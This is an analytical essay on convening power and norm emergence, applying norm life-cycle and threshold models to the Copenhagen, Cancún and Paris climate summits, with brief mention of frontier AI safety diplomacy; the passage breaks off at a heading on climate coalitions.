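# Convening power in emerging norm areas: AI safety and climate governance

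## What convening power is and how a new norm begins

Convening power is the ability to get the relevant parties to meet and to shape what they discuss, draft and agree, without being able to compel them. Governments use it most visibly, when they call a summit, draw up the guest list and circulate a draft statement, but coalitions of states and international organisations also have it. The convener is whoever calls the meeting, and often hosts and chairs it too, though another government can do either.

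Diplomats and officials use the term "convening power" loosely. *The World's Bank* (2020), a World Bank evaluation, found no common definition of convening and adopted "bringing together relevant actors to act collectively". That definition is broad enough to include trust funds and published data. The study of international rules needs a narrower sense, in which convening power is the influence that comes from choosing who meets, what they discuss and which text they work on.

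A state can also change conduct abroad through payment or through coercion, such as threats of sanctions or force. Large economies have market power as well. The best-known case is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of European Union rules beyond Europe. As Patrin (2021) summarises Bradford's argument, multinational companies adopt EU standards to keep their access to the EU market, then apply them to their production worldwide to avoid making a different version for each country. Once they have adjusted, they often press other governments for equally strict rules. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, a summary of the article in which Bradford set out the idea, distinguishes this mechanism from both sanctions and rules that governments negotiate together. The Brussels effect requires no meeting. Convening belongs with negotiated agreement,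 and a convener who relies on it alone uses neither payment nor threats.

In practice, convening and funding overlap. The World Bank can bring governments together partly because it can channel money to them, and some participants presumably come for the funding. Trust funds, financed mostly by rich countries and foundations, covered 64 percent of the Bank's budget for global work in fiscal years 2016 to 2018.

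Convening matters most in emerging norm areas, where states agree that some conduct needs rules but have not settled what the rules are. Parts of climate policy fit that description, as does the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI safety had no standing intergovernmental conference of its own when Britain called governments and companies to Bletchley Park in 2023. Climate diplomacy has the Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of the states that belong to the UN climate convention. A different government usually holds the COP's presidency each year and manages the agenda and the final text. The COP decides by consensus, so a decision passes without a vote if no party formally objects. The G20, a forum of large economies, also rotates its presidency yearly and cannot bind its members.

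### Norms and their life cycle

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. The standard account of how norms arise is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). They distinguish norms from other kinds of rule by this "ought". Actors who break a norm meet disapproval and usually feel obliged to explain themselves, so researchers can look for these explanations as evidence of a norm. In the 1990s, for example, the United States repeatedly explained why it had to keep using land mines in Korea. Its conduct there had not changed, but Finnemore and Sikkink treat the explanations as evidence that it recognised the emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. They therefore measure whether a norm exists separately from whether anyone's behaviour has changed.

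Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life cycle of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, "norm entrepreneurs", the people and organisations promoting the norm, try to persuade governments to adopt it, and few governments do so without pressure from campaigners at home. Once enough states have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point, though many norms never get that far. In the cascade that follows, more states adopt the norm because others have, wanting to conform, look legitimate or earn esteem. The norm is internalised when states take it for granted and stop arguing about it, as most have with votes for women.

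Finnemore and Sikkink's clearest numbers come from women's suffrage. By 1930, twenty states, about a third of those that existed, had given women the vote. That was eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, the first major American meeting on women's rights. About forty-eight more states followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel mines reached sixty states, also about a third, in May 1997, a few months before the rush to join the Ottawa treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. They concede that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will.

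The spread of a norm depends on which states support it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain were critical to a land mine ban because they produced mines, unlike countries that neither made nor used them. Their decision to back the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the mine ban did without the United States. How much it can achieve without them depends on the harm it addresses. A mine ban that covers most armies still protects people from most mines, but a rule on frontier AI may achieve much less if it omits one of the few countries able to build it.

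Norm entrepreneurs need an organisational platform, Finnemore and Sikkink's term for a body from which to promote a norm. A convener can supply one. The platform is probably most useful while the norm is emerging, when governments have not fixed their views. Finnemore and Sikkink cite psychological experiments in which people relied more on a group's judgment when the facts were ambiguous, though they warn that findings about individuals do not easily apply to states.

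A norm can spread without a convener. Women's suffrage became a global norm with almost no help from international organisations. Latin America had an intergovernmental commission on women from 1928 and most other regions had nothing similar, yet the norm cascaded in much the same way across all of them.

Much of the research on norms traces how existing rules spread. *International commissions as norm entrepreneurs* (Madokoro, 2019) instead examines how a norm's content gets written, using the case of the commission that in 2001 proposed a "responsibility to protect" populations from mass atrocities. Madokoro calls a proposal that only its promoters accept a "normative idea", and reserves "norm" for an expectation that the wider community shares. This distinction is useful for reading summit declarations, which states endorse without taking on legal duties. A declaration may record a norm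 or only an idea of the host's that the other states did not think worth opposing.

### What a convener controls

The most obvious thing a convener can control is who is invited. A COP presidency has little say over this, since every party to the convention has a seat, but a government that calls its own summit can choose. It usually has to trade agreement against influence, because a few like-minded states will agree on more, but the result may not matter if a critical state is missing. The kind of participant matters too. The International Labour Organization seats unions and employers beside governments, and Finnemore and Sikkink report that this structure strongly influences the norms the organization promotes.

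The convener also chooses the subject, its name and the breadth of the agenda. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while the practice was called "female circumcision". A wide agenda lets states trade a concession on one item for a gain on another, but one that is too wide leaves no time to settle anything. States notice who makes these choices. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament talks that began in Geneva in 1962, and non-aligned members complained that the talks responded so poorly to requests from the UN General Assembly because the co-chairs controlled the agenda.

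Venue includes both the place where people meet and the rank at which they meet, and rank can have legal effects. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia wanted the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, and an ordinary meeting would have required its representative to submit credentials for the Council to approve. Britain held the Council's presidency in January 1992 and called a summit of leaders. *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2010) explains that heads of state and government may sit on the Council without credentials. Russia took the seat without a vote on whether it should.

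A meeting's date sets a deadline, and a convener can also time the meeting for when an issue has attention. The World Bank's evaluators list a response to a crisis or an urgent need among the conditions that favour success. Governments cannot schedule crises, so the convener mostly controls how quickly it responds to one.

Writing the first draft may matter more than any of these. Fifty delegations with fifty proposals have no common text to negotiate over. Once they accept a single draft from the convener or the chair, every later argument is about changing that draft. A delegation that wants something different has to use effort and goodwill to get it, and any passage that nobody challenges stays as the drafter wrote it.

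A chair opens and closes sessions, decides who speaks and when, and sums up what the participants have agreed. The summary is especially important under consensus, because the chair judges whether an objection still prevents a decision. At Cancún in 2010, for example, Mexico's presidency declared the climate decisions adopted over Bolivia's protest.

Whether an agreed text survives depends a good deal on what the convener does after the meeting, such as naming the next host, setting up a secretariat or asking for progress reports. After the first Geneva Convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules of war to their soldiers, and it collected and publicised violations. The World Bank's evaluators concluded from 210 interviews and a review of more than 200 examples that sustained engagement over many years is usually necessary for transformative results,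 but not sufficient. They also found that partners gave stronger support to initiatives they had helped to design. The head of one partner organisation criticised the Bank's attitude as "we believe in convening, and we are in charge".

### Why states accept a chair

Jonas Tallberg's *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006) offers the most developed explanation of why governments, which guard their authority, let one of their number run a meeting. It argues that states bargaining without a chair run into problems they cannot easily solve themselves. Their agenda becomes overcrowded or keeps shifting, because each proposal appeals to a different coalition. They may have no one to speak for them to outsiders, and they may fail to reach a deal that all of them would have accepted.

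That last failure comes from secrecy. Suppose one state would accept an emissions cut of up to 30 percent and another would accept any cut of 20 percent or more. Both could accept any figure from 20 to 30 percent. But a state that reveals its limit invites the other to push it there, so in public the first offers 10 and the second demands 40, and they may well fail to agree. A chair can meet each state privately and hear something closer to its real limit. Once the chair knows that the limits overlap, it can put 25 percent in the draft without revealing either limit.

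The same knowledge lets the chair favour itself. Both states would also accept 21 or 29, so a chair with a stake in the outcome can choose the number it prefers. Tallberg assumes that chairs will do this when they can. States give the chair private information and control of procedure so that it can find an agreement, but the chair can also use both to pull the agreement towards its own preference.

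States know this and limit it. *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, an earlier conference paper by Tallberg (2002), describes the restraints. If the chair rotates, each government tolerates some self-interest from the current holder because its own turn will come. Expectations of neutrality restrain a chair who cares about its reputation. The decision rule matters most for the forums described above. Where one objection can block a text, the chair can win support only for agreements that every party prefers to no agreement, and the outcome tends towards the lowest common denominator. Blavoukos and Bourantonis add that a vague mandate and plenty of political support give a chair more freedom, while close oversight gives it less. They treat consensus and unanimity as equally constraining, since both need everyone's assent.

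The theory may apply less well to conveners than to chairs. Tallberg tested it mainly on negotiations in the European Union, whose members bargain with each other constantly and expect to continue. The theory also describes states that delegate powers to a chair, whereas a government that calls a summit on its own initiative has no such powers until its guests grant them by attending. Guests can withdraw those powers by staying away next time or sending someone junior.

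### Ten states and a gap

A simple model from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how a meeting can start a cascade without changing anyone's mind. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's running example was a riot, in which a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all hundred riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the crowd is almost identical, but only the first person riots.

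Granovetter's threshold model of a riot can also be applied to states adopting a new norm. The number of adopters in the next round equals the number of states whose threshold is at or below the present number of adopters. If ten states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the state with threshold 0 adopts unprompted, the second adopts once there is one adopter, and the third once there are two. The next two states each need four adopters, but there are only three, so adoption stops.

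| States that have adopted | States whose threshold is at or below that number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 |

The process stops where the two columns match, at three adopters and at ten. Suppose a meeting lets the two states with threshold 4 commit together, without changing any state's preferences. Each can now count four other adopters, the three early ones and its partner, so its threshold is met. There are now five adopters, enough for the state with threshold 5 to join. That makes six, enough for the next state, and adoption continues this way until there are ten.

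Either state could have started the chain alone, because the other would then have followed. But the first to move would have had to act before it was ready, trusting the other to do the same. A joint pledge removes that risk if each state believes the other's pledge, which it may not when breaking a pledge carries no penalty. Someone also has to know that each state would move if the other did. Neither has much reason to reveal this, and a convener who has talked to both in private is well placed to discover it.

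In this model, the point at which a norm tips depends on how the thresholds are spread, which may also be why Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third figure is a rough regularity at best. With different thresholds, the group that stuck at three in ten could as easily have stuck at one or seven.

A meeting cannot win over a state that would lose from the norm whatever others did. Granovetter allowed for people who would never join, and how many others adopt depends heavily on where in the chain such a state sits. If it replaces the state with threshold 9, the other nine still adopt. If it replaces the state with threshold 5, the two states with threshold 4 can still commit together, but adoption then stops at five. The next state requires six other adopters, and no joint pledge among the remaining four can satisfy everyone who makes it. In the model, every state also counts equally, but if the refuser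 is a critical state, the problem may remain much the same even if the other nine adopt.

The attempt to enlarge the Security Council in 1997 ran into this limit. Razali Ismail, Malaysia's ambassador to the UN, led the negotiations. According to Blavoukos and Bourantonis, he held meetings with 165 of the 185 member states before presenting a plan. The General Assembly never voted on it. Pakistan, Argentina and Mexico were among the most determined opponents, because they did not want regional rivals such as India and Brizil to gain permanent seats. Better information about their position could not have helped. Changing the position of such a state requires changing what it stands to gain or lose, through payment, pressure or rewriting the norm, and a convener can ordinarily only rewrite the norm.

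### Attendance, text and conduct

One can judge a convener by who came, what text they agreed on, and whether anyone's conduct changed. Attendance is easy to check and shows convening power in its most basic sense. The text needs closer reading because a long declaration may commit nobody to anything, but it is public and can be compared with earlier drafts and declarations. The World Bank's evaluators used a similar sequence, from shared understanding to shared solutions to shared implementation.

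A norm is meant to change conduct, but changes in conduct are the hardest result to credit to the convener. States that sign a pledge often already intended to comply, so they may behave better than other states even if the pledge had no effect. Prices, elections and new technology also change conduct. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence argue in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* that what states and officials do can change without a prior change in formal or informal rules, so a declaration may only record what its signatories had already begun to do. Record-keeping is also poor. The World Bank's evaluators had access to the Bank's staff and budget data but still could not describe the combined effect of its convening, because the initiatives were so varied and the Bank had no system for tracking their results.

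In the ten-state example, an outside observer would see three adopters before the meeting and ten after it, and might credit the convener with converting seven governments, when the meeting acted directly on only two. If a single state had a threshold of 3 instead of 4, all ten would adopt without a meeting, and a summit held that same week would look just as successful. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the states would have done otherwise. The nearest thing to a test is a forum where the parties and the subject stay much the same while the convener changes. The COP comes closer to this than most forums because it has a new presidency each year.

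## Three hosts of UN climate summits: Copenhagen 2009, Cancún 2010 and Paris 2015

Copenhagen in December 2009 and Cancún a year later are the best-known pair of summits for comparing hosts. Nearly the same governments negotiated over nearly the same issues, first under a Danish presidency and then under a Mexican one. They failed to adopt an agreement at Copenhagen, then adopted one with much the same terms at Cancún. Monheim (2015), in *The management of multilateral negotiations*, argues that how the two hosts ran their meetings was a major reason for the difference, because states' power and interests hardly changed in a year. France studied its predecessors' mistakes before it held the presidency in 2015, and its conference ended with the Paris Agreement.

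All three hosts inherited a dispute over how to divide obligations between rich and developing countries. The 1992 climate convention calls for rich countries to do more than poor ones, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries alone. By 2009 China, India and other developing economies were among the largest emitters, and the United States, which had never ratified Kyoto, wanted a single treaty that covered them. Most developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, which set no binding targets for them.

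### Two Danish strategies

Denmark campaigned to host the 2009 conference. The COP presidency rotates between regions and a Latin American country was next in line, but the Danish government persuaded the other parties to let Denmark take the turn. *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup 2010) reports from interviews with Danish ministers and civil servants that the government also hoped to repair the country's image after the crisis over newspaper cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. It therefore wanted a visible Danish success. That aim was hard to reconcile with the presidency's customary role, which is to work for all the parties, set aside its own country's interests and leave proposals to the negotiating groups.

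Two parts of the government prepared for the conference in different ways. Connie Hedegaard, the climate minister, and her chief negotiator, Thomas Becker, tried to build trust inside the UN process. From 2005 Hedegaard brought twenty to thirty ministers together in the Greenland Dialogue, six informal meetings where they could talk without formal instructions. The prime minister's office had little faith in the UN process and planned to get a deal from heads of government, bypassing the UN negotiators if necessary. Its model was an EU summit in December 2002, where Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then prime minister, had closed the deal on enlarging the Union. But the climate convention has many more members than the EU, and they trust each other much less.

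The prime minister's office and Hedegaard's ministry never settled who was in charge. Fogh Rasmussen left for NATO in April 2009, and his successor, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, kept the strategy. That spring the prime minister's office received an American invitation to talks among the major economies and did not tell the ministry, which heard about it from the Americans. Other delegations asked whether they were hearing from "Denmark no. 1 or Denmark no. 2", as Yvo de Boer, the head of the UN climate secretariat, put it. Becker, one of the few rich-country negotiators on warm terms with colleagues from developing countries, resigned in October.

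### The Danish text

Over the summer of 2009 the Danish prime minister's office began writing its own compromise draft, and in the autumn it tested the draft on other leaders one at a time. Most were allies in Europe, North America and Australia, though the Danes also consulted China, India, Brazil, Mexico and others. The delegations never agreed to work from the Danish draft. One senior Danish official told Meilstrup that it was too far from the UN negotiators' texts.

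Shortly before the conference, the prime minister's office invited twenty to thirty countries to discuss the draft. The United States, Russia and China refused to come without seeing it first, so the office sent it, although Hedegaard had warned against letting copies circulate. On the conference's second day, *The Guardian* published a version dated 27 November. It left out the Kyoto Protocol, and developing countries took it as proof that Denmark was working for rich countries. It did not calm anyone that the leak contained only half of the proposal, or that Sudan, whose delegate led the protests, had seen the text before the conference. De Boer wrote to his staff that the draft "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop".

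On 16 December, with two days left, Løkke Rasmussen took over the chair from Hedegaard and the presidency announced that it would present a new version. Delegates attacked this as "text from the sky". Even Britain and Australia opposed introducing it, and Denmark never presented it.

By then more than a hundred heads of state and government were arriving, and there was no agreement for them to sign. On Thursday night the prime minister recruited a small group of leaders to produce a short text, and by Friday morning 26 of them (up to 30 by other counts) were drafting it themselves. They got stuck on China's resistance to outside verification of its emissions, and on the American refusal to cut emissions by more than 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020. That evening Barack Obama walked uninvited into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five of them agreed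 on a deal. Obama announced it to reporters and left before the full conference had discussed it.

The other parties had about an hour to consider the text, according to *How France Delivered COP21*, a policy brief from Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute (Tørstad 2026). The closing session lasted through the night. According to a Harvard Kennedy School case study, the chair kept ignoring requests to speak from Claudia Salerno of Venezuela, who banged her country's nameplate on the table until her hand bled. Sudan, Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela were among the countries that refused to adopt a text written in secret. Løkke Rasmussen called for a vote, although the body decides by consensus, and told the delegates he was not familiar with "your procedures". After more than seven hours, the parties "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord, acknowledging it without adopting it.

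The Accord was more substantial than its reception suggests. It set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C, promised poor countries $30 billion over three years and $100 billion a year by 2020, and invited each country to register its own emissions target. Within months, 122 countries producing about 90 percent of world emissions had associated themselves with it. Convening does not fully explain this support. Leaked cables showed that the United States threatened to withdraw aid from countries that did not submit a pledge, as *Making the Paris Agreement* (Allan, Roger and colleagues, 2023) recounts.

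Danish disarray was only one reason for the failure. Lilleholt (2015), Denmark's climate minister at the time of the Paris conference, blamed the financial crisis and national interests, though Meilstrup thinks the crisis strengthened the case for green investment. The presence of so many leaders, which Denmark had worked hard to secure, is a more convincing cause, because heads of government, unlike ministers, cannot refer a question to a superior when they are stuck. *Copenhagen and the Consequences* argues that officials wasted the first week because they expected their superiors to rescue the talks in the second. BusinessGreen's *Presence of world leaders "paralysed" climate summit, UN letter claims* reported that De Boer also thought the leaders had paralysed decisions.

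### Mexico's open door

Mexico's president dealt early with the rivalry between his ministries by making the foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, president of the conference and having the environment ministry advise her on substance. Espinosa and her chief adviser were experienced multilateral diplomats, and Monheim concludes that such experience matters more in a host than deep knowledge of climate policy. The UN secretariat had a new head, who supported the Mexicans behind the scenes, whereas the previous head, de Boer, had often been at odds with the Danes.

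The Mexicans promised repeatedly that there would be "no Mexican text". During the year they held informal consultations on the hardest subjects, such as finance and how to monitor countries' pledges. They also courted governments that had felt neglected at Copenhagen, including members of the Latin American bloc ALBA such as Bolivia, Venezuela and Nicaragua. More than 190 delegations cannot draft together, so small groups still did much of the work at Cancún, but any delegation could walk in. Ministers from rich and developing countries led the consultations in the second week.

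Espinosa did issue a compromise text on the last day, and delegates gave her a standing ovation, although Løkke Rasmussen had faced a revolt for proposing to do much the same. Presumably the negotiators accepted the Mexican text because they had seen enough of the consultations to know where it came from. "No Mexican text" was also partly a slogan, and Monheim advises hosts both to make their meetings transparent and to brand them that way.

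Bolivia then refused to accept any document without binding emissions cuts. According to the Green Party of Canada's notes of the session, its delegate argued that consensus means nobody rejects the text, and that even Copenhagen's president had not dared to declare a text adopted despite objections. At about 3:45 a.m., Espinosa declared both decisions adopted. TWN's *Cancún Update No.19* (2010) recorded the adoption and her reply to Bolivia that one delegation's objection did not amount to a lack of consensus.

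Monheim calls this a borderline ruling, and it held because the other parties accepted it. Cuba and Venezuela, which had helped Bolivia block the Accord a year earlier, did not join its objection this time. A chair can overrule one objector much more easily than four, so the months Mexico spent on ALBA may have mattered more than anything Espinosa did that night.

The Cancún Agreements brought Copenhagen's emissions pledges into the UN process, as The Hindu reported at the time in *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun*. They also provided for a Green Climate Fund to channel money to developing countries, and for programmes on forests and on adapting to a warmer climate.

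### What 55 insiders told Monheim

Monheim interviewed 55 people for about an hour each. They included senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials, the Danish and Mexican organisers, and observers.

| Subject | Copenhagen | Cancún |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 100% called the process not transparent | 76% called it transparent |
| Inclusion | 97% called it exclusive | 87% called it inclusive |
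| Organisers | About 50% credited the climate minister's team with expertise; nearly 100% complained of the prime minister's team's inexperience | Almost all praised the manner of the foreign minister and her adviser |
| President | All said the prime minister soon lost authority | 95% supported the foreign minister |

From these interviews, Monheim identifies four factors that make agreement more likely. One is transparency and inclusion. Negotiators who know where a text came from can defend it at home, and a country that wants to block it can't use unfair procedure as an excuse. Another is capable organisers, which mostly means that they know the rules and don't fight each other. A third is delegates' acceptance of the conference president's authority, which matters most in the final hours.

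The last factor is "constructive arguing", in which negotiators explain the interests behind their positions. Monheim contrasts it with bargaining, where each side restates its demand and waits for the other to move. Informal talks before a summit encourage constructive arguing because nobody has to sign anything. It can be hard to sustain, though. Negotiators argued constructively in the Greenland Dialogue but went back to trading demands when the Copenhagen conference opened.

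A chair can discover where two states' limits overlap, but Monheim reports that trust in the president can also move those limits. One lead negotiator told him that their delegation had disliked parts of the Cancún text but accepted it because of Espinosa's authority. If that is common, a trusted host can get agreements that discreet mediation would not have found. But a government that had simply decided the text was good enough might also credit the chair out of courtesy.

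### Did only the host change?

The Accord's history is Monheim's best evidence that power does not explain the difference. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa all backed it at Copenhagen, but the conference did not adopt it. A year later at Cancún, the same countries backed much the same terms, and the conference adopted them.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The quotations that Monheim dates come from 2011, when everybody knew that Copenhagen had failed and Cancún had succeeded, and people who know how a meeting ended tend to remember its procedures accordingly. Nor is it clear how many people answered each question. No whole number of people out of 55 comes to 97 percent, so that figure presumably leaves some of them out. Tørstad cites a count of governments' own statements in which negative judgments of Copenhagen's procedures outnumbered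 positive ones by nearly four to one. About a fifth of those judgments were therefore positive, whereas Monheim's interviewees were unanimous on transparency. The leaked draft and the feud between the ministries are not products of hindsight, however, and the prime minister's remark about procedures is on the conference's webcast.

Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge specialist in climate negotiations, praised Monheim's book on these summits in Global Policy's *Book Review* but raised a different difficulty. Denmark and Mexico used many of the same techniques, she noted, but delegates forgave Mexico for what they held against Denmark. If delegates judged the procedures by how much they trusted the host, good procedures cannot be the only source of that trust. She also noted that the successful negotiations Monheim studied all had hosts from developing countries, while the failed ones had hosts from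 rich countries. She thinks developing countries, which are the majority in these talks, are more willing to accept the authority of one of their own. Depledge was writing before the Paris conference, where a rich European host succeeded.

Copenhagen also contributed a good deal to Cancún's success. Many of Monheim's interviewees said that they had built on the Accord, and he lists this "stepping stone" effect among the causes of Mexico's success. Depledge gives it much more weight, arguing that the political breakthrough came at Copenhagen, despite the disorder there, and that Cancún's main achievement was to ratify it.

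The same problem affects the wider research. Monheim's *The 'power of process'* (2013), a doctoral thesis based on 62 interviews, adds a pair of trade negotiations (Seattle in 1999 and Doha in 2001) and a pair on biosafety (Cartagena in 1999 and Montreal in 2000). In all three pairs the failure came first, so the later host always had an earlier draft, a better idea of what each country would refuse, and the earlier host's mistakes to learn from. A well-run success followed by a badly run failure on the same question would separate the effect of management from that of learning, but states seldom reopen a question they have just settled.

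Governments' interests changed in part between 2009 and 2010. As Monheim says, the costs of cutting emissions and of climate damage stayed much the same. But governments had more to lose by blocking a text. Negotiators told Monheim they feared that another collapse would end the UN process and move the talks to small meetings of powerful states, where small countries would have no say. Agreeing had also become easier, because many governments had already registered targets under the Accord. Depledge adds that Cancún had fewer delegates, few heads of state and much lower expectations. In Granovetter's model, several states' thresholds had probably fallen before Espinosa opened the conference.

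According to Depledge, Denmark and Mexico swapped turns, and without the Danish campaign Mexico would have hosted in 2009 and Denmark in 2010. A Mexican presidency in 2009 would probably have avoided the leaked draft and the confusion in the chair. It would still have faced the quarrel between the United States and China and the world's expectation of a full treaty, without an earlier compromise to fall back on. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Monheim's, that Mexico's management helped turn an existing bargain into a decision that all but one of the parties would accept.

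### How France built a text

France prepared partly by studying Copenhagen. Monheim briefed its negotiating team in April 2014, and Antoine Michon, a senior member, later said the session had helped structure the team's approach. His remark was published by the Grantham Research Institute, where Monheim was a visiting fellow. France also had one of the world's largest diplomatic services. According to The Irish Times' *Clinching Paris COP21 deal*, Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister and president of the conference, asked ambassadors for monthly reports on climate policy in the countries where they served and brought key ministers to Paris three times in the months before the conference.

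At the preparatory meetings, ministers could make only short general remarks before they split into groups to answer questions they had not seen in advance, according to *Conference Diplomacy*, an account by Norway's chief climate negotiator (Brun, 2016). France also moved the heads of government from the end of the conference to the opening, where they could lend it their support without having to draft anything.

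During the two weeks, the French held short meetings with every delegation, mainly to listen. According to Tørstad, teams of regional experts tracked what each country would refuse and where it might compromise. This takes a lot of staff, and Tørstad warns future hosts that an inclusive process is expensive. Some smaller governments may be unable to afford one.

France did not present a draft of its own at the start. Pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, led overnight talks on the difficult subjects. Officials turned the results into text, and each evening all the parties met to review progress. France circulated new drafts each morning and gave some of the drafting to delegations with a strong interest in a topic, including a few that had obstructed earlier negotiations. Many countries could therefore find their own wording in the final agreement, which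 made it harder for them to claim that others had written it.

Paris still had closed meetings. *Takeaways From COP21* (Livingston 2015) describes "many secretive huddles", and Brun describes night sessions that admitted only country representatives and drew mainly those who cared most about the issue. Allan and colleagues, some of whom were there, saw few backroom deals in Paris itself. Small groups drafted text at both Copenhagen and Paris, but at Paris the other parties knew about the groups, had usually had some say in who represented them, and saw the results while there was still time to object.

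The French were not neutral about the result either. With the UN secretariat, they had worked out "landing zones", the outcomes they expected on the hard issues, but they kept these to themselves. Brun recounts that Norway and Saint Lucia, which were leading the talks on the temperature goal, told Fabius that the most ambitious option would have to be dropped for everyone to accept the text. He told them to keep it in. France then lobbied the strongest opponents through its own diplomatic channels, and the High Ambition Coalition, a group of countries from both sides of the old divide, pressed for it in the negotiating rooms.

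The Paris Agreement commits the parties to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The United States and other rich countries accepted the lower figure in exchange for a statement that the provisions on climate damage created no liability or right to compensation. According to Allan and colleagues, France also offered India references to "climate justice" in the text and helped it launch an international solar alliance. The alliance was a side benefit, so France's help with it was somewhat closer to offering an inducement than to pure convening.

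That exchange with Fabius is the clearest sign from the three summits that a host changed the content of an agreement. A presidency that only looked for common ground would have dropped the 1.5°C goal. However, the evidence is the account of a negotiator who admired the French and wanted the same outcome. As at Cancún, the president adopted the agreement without unanimous support. Brun records one objection to the adoption on 12 December 2015, from Nicaragua.

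### The bargain between Washington and Beijing

Much of the Paris Agreement was in place before Fabius took the chair. Allan and colleagues divide its design into five parts: shared goals, participation by all countries, targets that each country sets for itself, a legally binding form, and a mechanism for raising the targets over time. They conclude that participation, self-set targets and legal form were effectively settled before the final negotiations. The 2011 Durban conference had called for an outcome with legal force that applied to all countries. The 2013 Warsaw conference had endorsed "nationally determined contributions", which developed from the self-set targets of the Copenhagen Accord. By the opening day in Paris, 186 of the 196 parties had submitted their contributions.

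The most important step outside the UN process came on 12 November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping published the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and aimed to get about 20 percent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. The two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gases, and China had never before agreed to a peak, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the deal.

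The treaty also took wording from the announcement. Since 1992 the convention had included the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", which developing countries read as a promise that rich countries would act first. Obama and Xi added "in light of different national circumstances", and the Paris Agreement uses nearly the same words. The addition let governments replace the fixed division between rich and poor countries with a scale on which each country chose its own place. The two largest emitters already shared this formula, so France had the easier task of persuading others to accept it instead of writing a compromise itself.

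The two powers reached a further understanding in September 2015. Fabius told Allan and colleagues that a joint position was much better than separate ones, because any country thinking of blocking the deal now knew it would have neither power's support. The countries that blocked the Accord in 2009 seem to have had such support. Meilstrup writes that more powerful members of the developing countries' group stayed silent and let them block it.

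The United States and China reached an agreement with each other in both the Copenhagen and Paris negotiations. In 2009 they did so a few hours before the closing session, and the other parties could only accept or reject the result. In 2014 they did so thirteen months before the Paris summit, which gave the other parties time to add their own demands and gave the host something to build on. Tørstad advises presidencies to secure this kind of agreement before the conference starts. A host can encourage it, but Xie Zhenghua, China's chief negotiator, told Allan and colleagues that his government had decided based on its own needs, not because of pressure from others.

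Copenhagen shows that a deal between the largest emitters is not enough to get a text adopted by consensus, but none of the three hosts succeeded without such a deal. France's own contribution was probably the broad support for the agreement and its more ambitious parts, especially the 1.5°C goal and the five-yearly reviews.

### The Paris norm since 2015

The Agreement legally requires each party to submit a target and report on its progress, but not to meet the target. It promotes the norm that every country should set a climate goal, explain it to the others and strengthen it every five years. This design suited the Obama administration, which did not expect the Senate to ratify a treaty with binding targets and planned to join by executive action. A later president could leave the same way, and Donald Trump took the United States out in 2020. Joe Biden brought it back in 2021. Trump ordered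 a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later.

Other governments have mostly kept to the procedure. About two thirds of countries had submitted new targets by the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment in October 2026, a summary of which is reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The new targets would cut them by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, but returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after a temporary overshoot that the UN agency now considers unavoidable, would take a cut of 45 percent.

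Projected warming has fallen more under actual policies than under countries' pledges. Before the Paris conference, Brun notes, the research group Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C of warming by 2100 from the policies then in force and 2.7°C if countries kept their promises. The UN agency now expects 2.8°C from current policies and 2.6°C with the pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The two organisations use different methods, so the comparison is rough. It is even harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the Agreement, because solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and cheap solar panels would have displaced some coal without a treaty.

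## Climate coalitions of willing states: the High Ambition Coalition, the coal alliance and Santa Marta

A government can convene others on climate policy without presiding over a UN summit. It can gather allies to press a demand inside the negotiations, as the Marshall Islands did before the Paris conference, or start a separate group with its own pledge, as Britain and Canada did on coal in 2017. In both cases it chooses whom to invite, which a COP president cannot do. If it starts a separate group, states outside that group cannot block what the members agree.

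### The Marshall Islands and the 1.5°C goal

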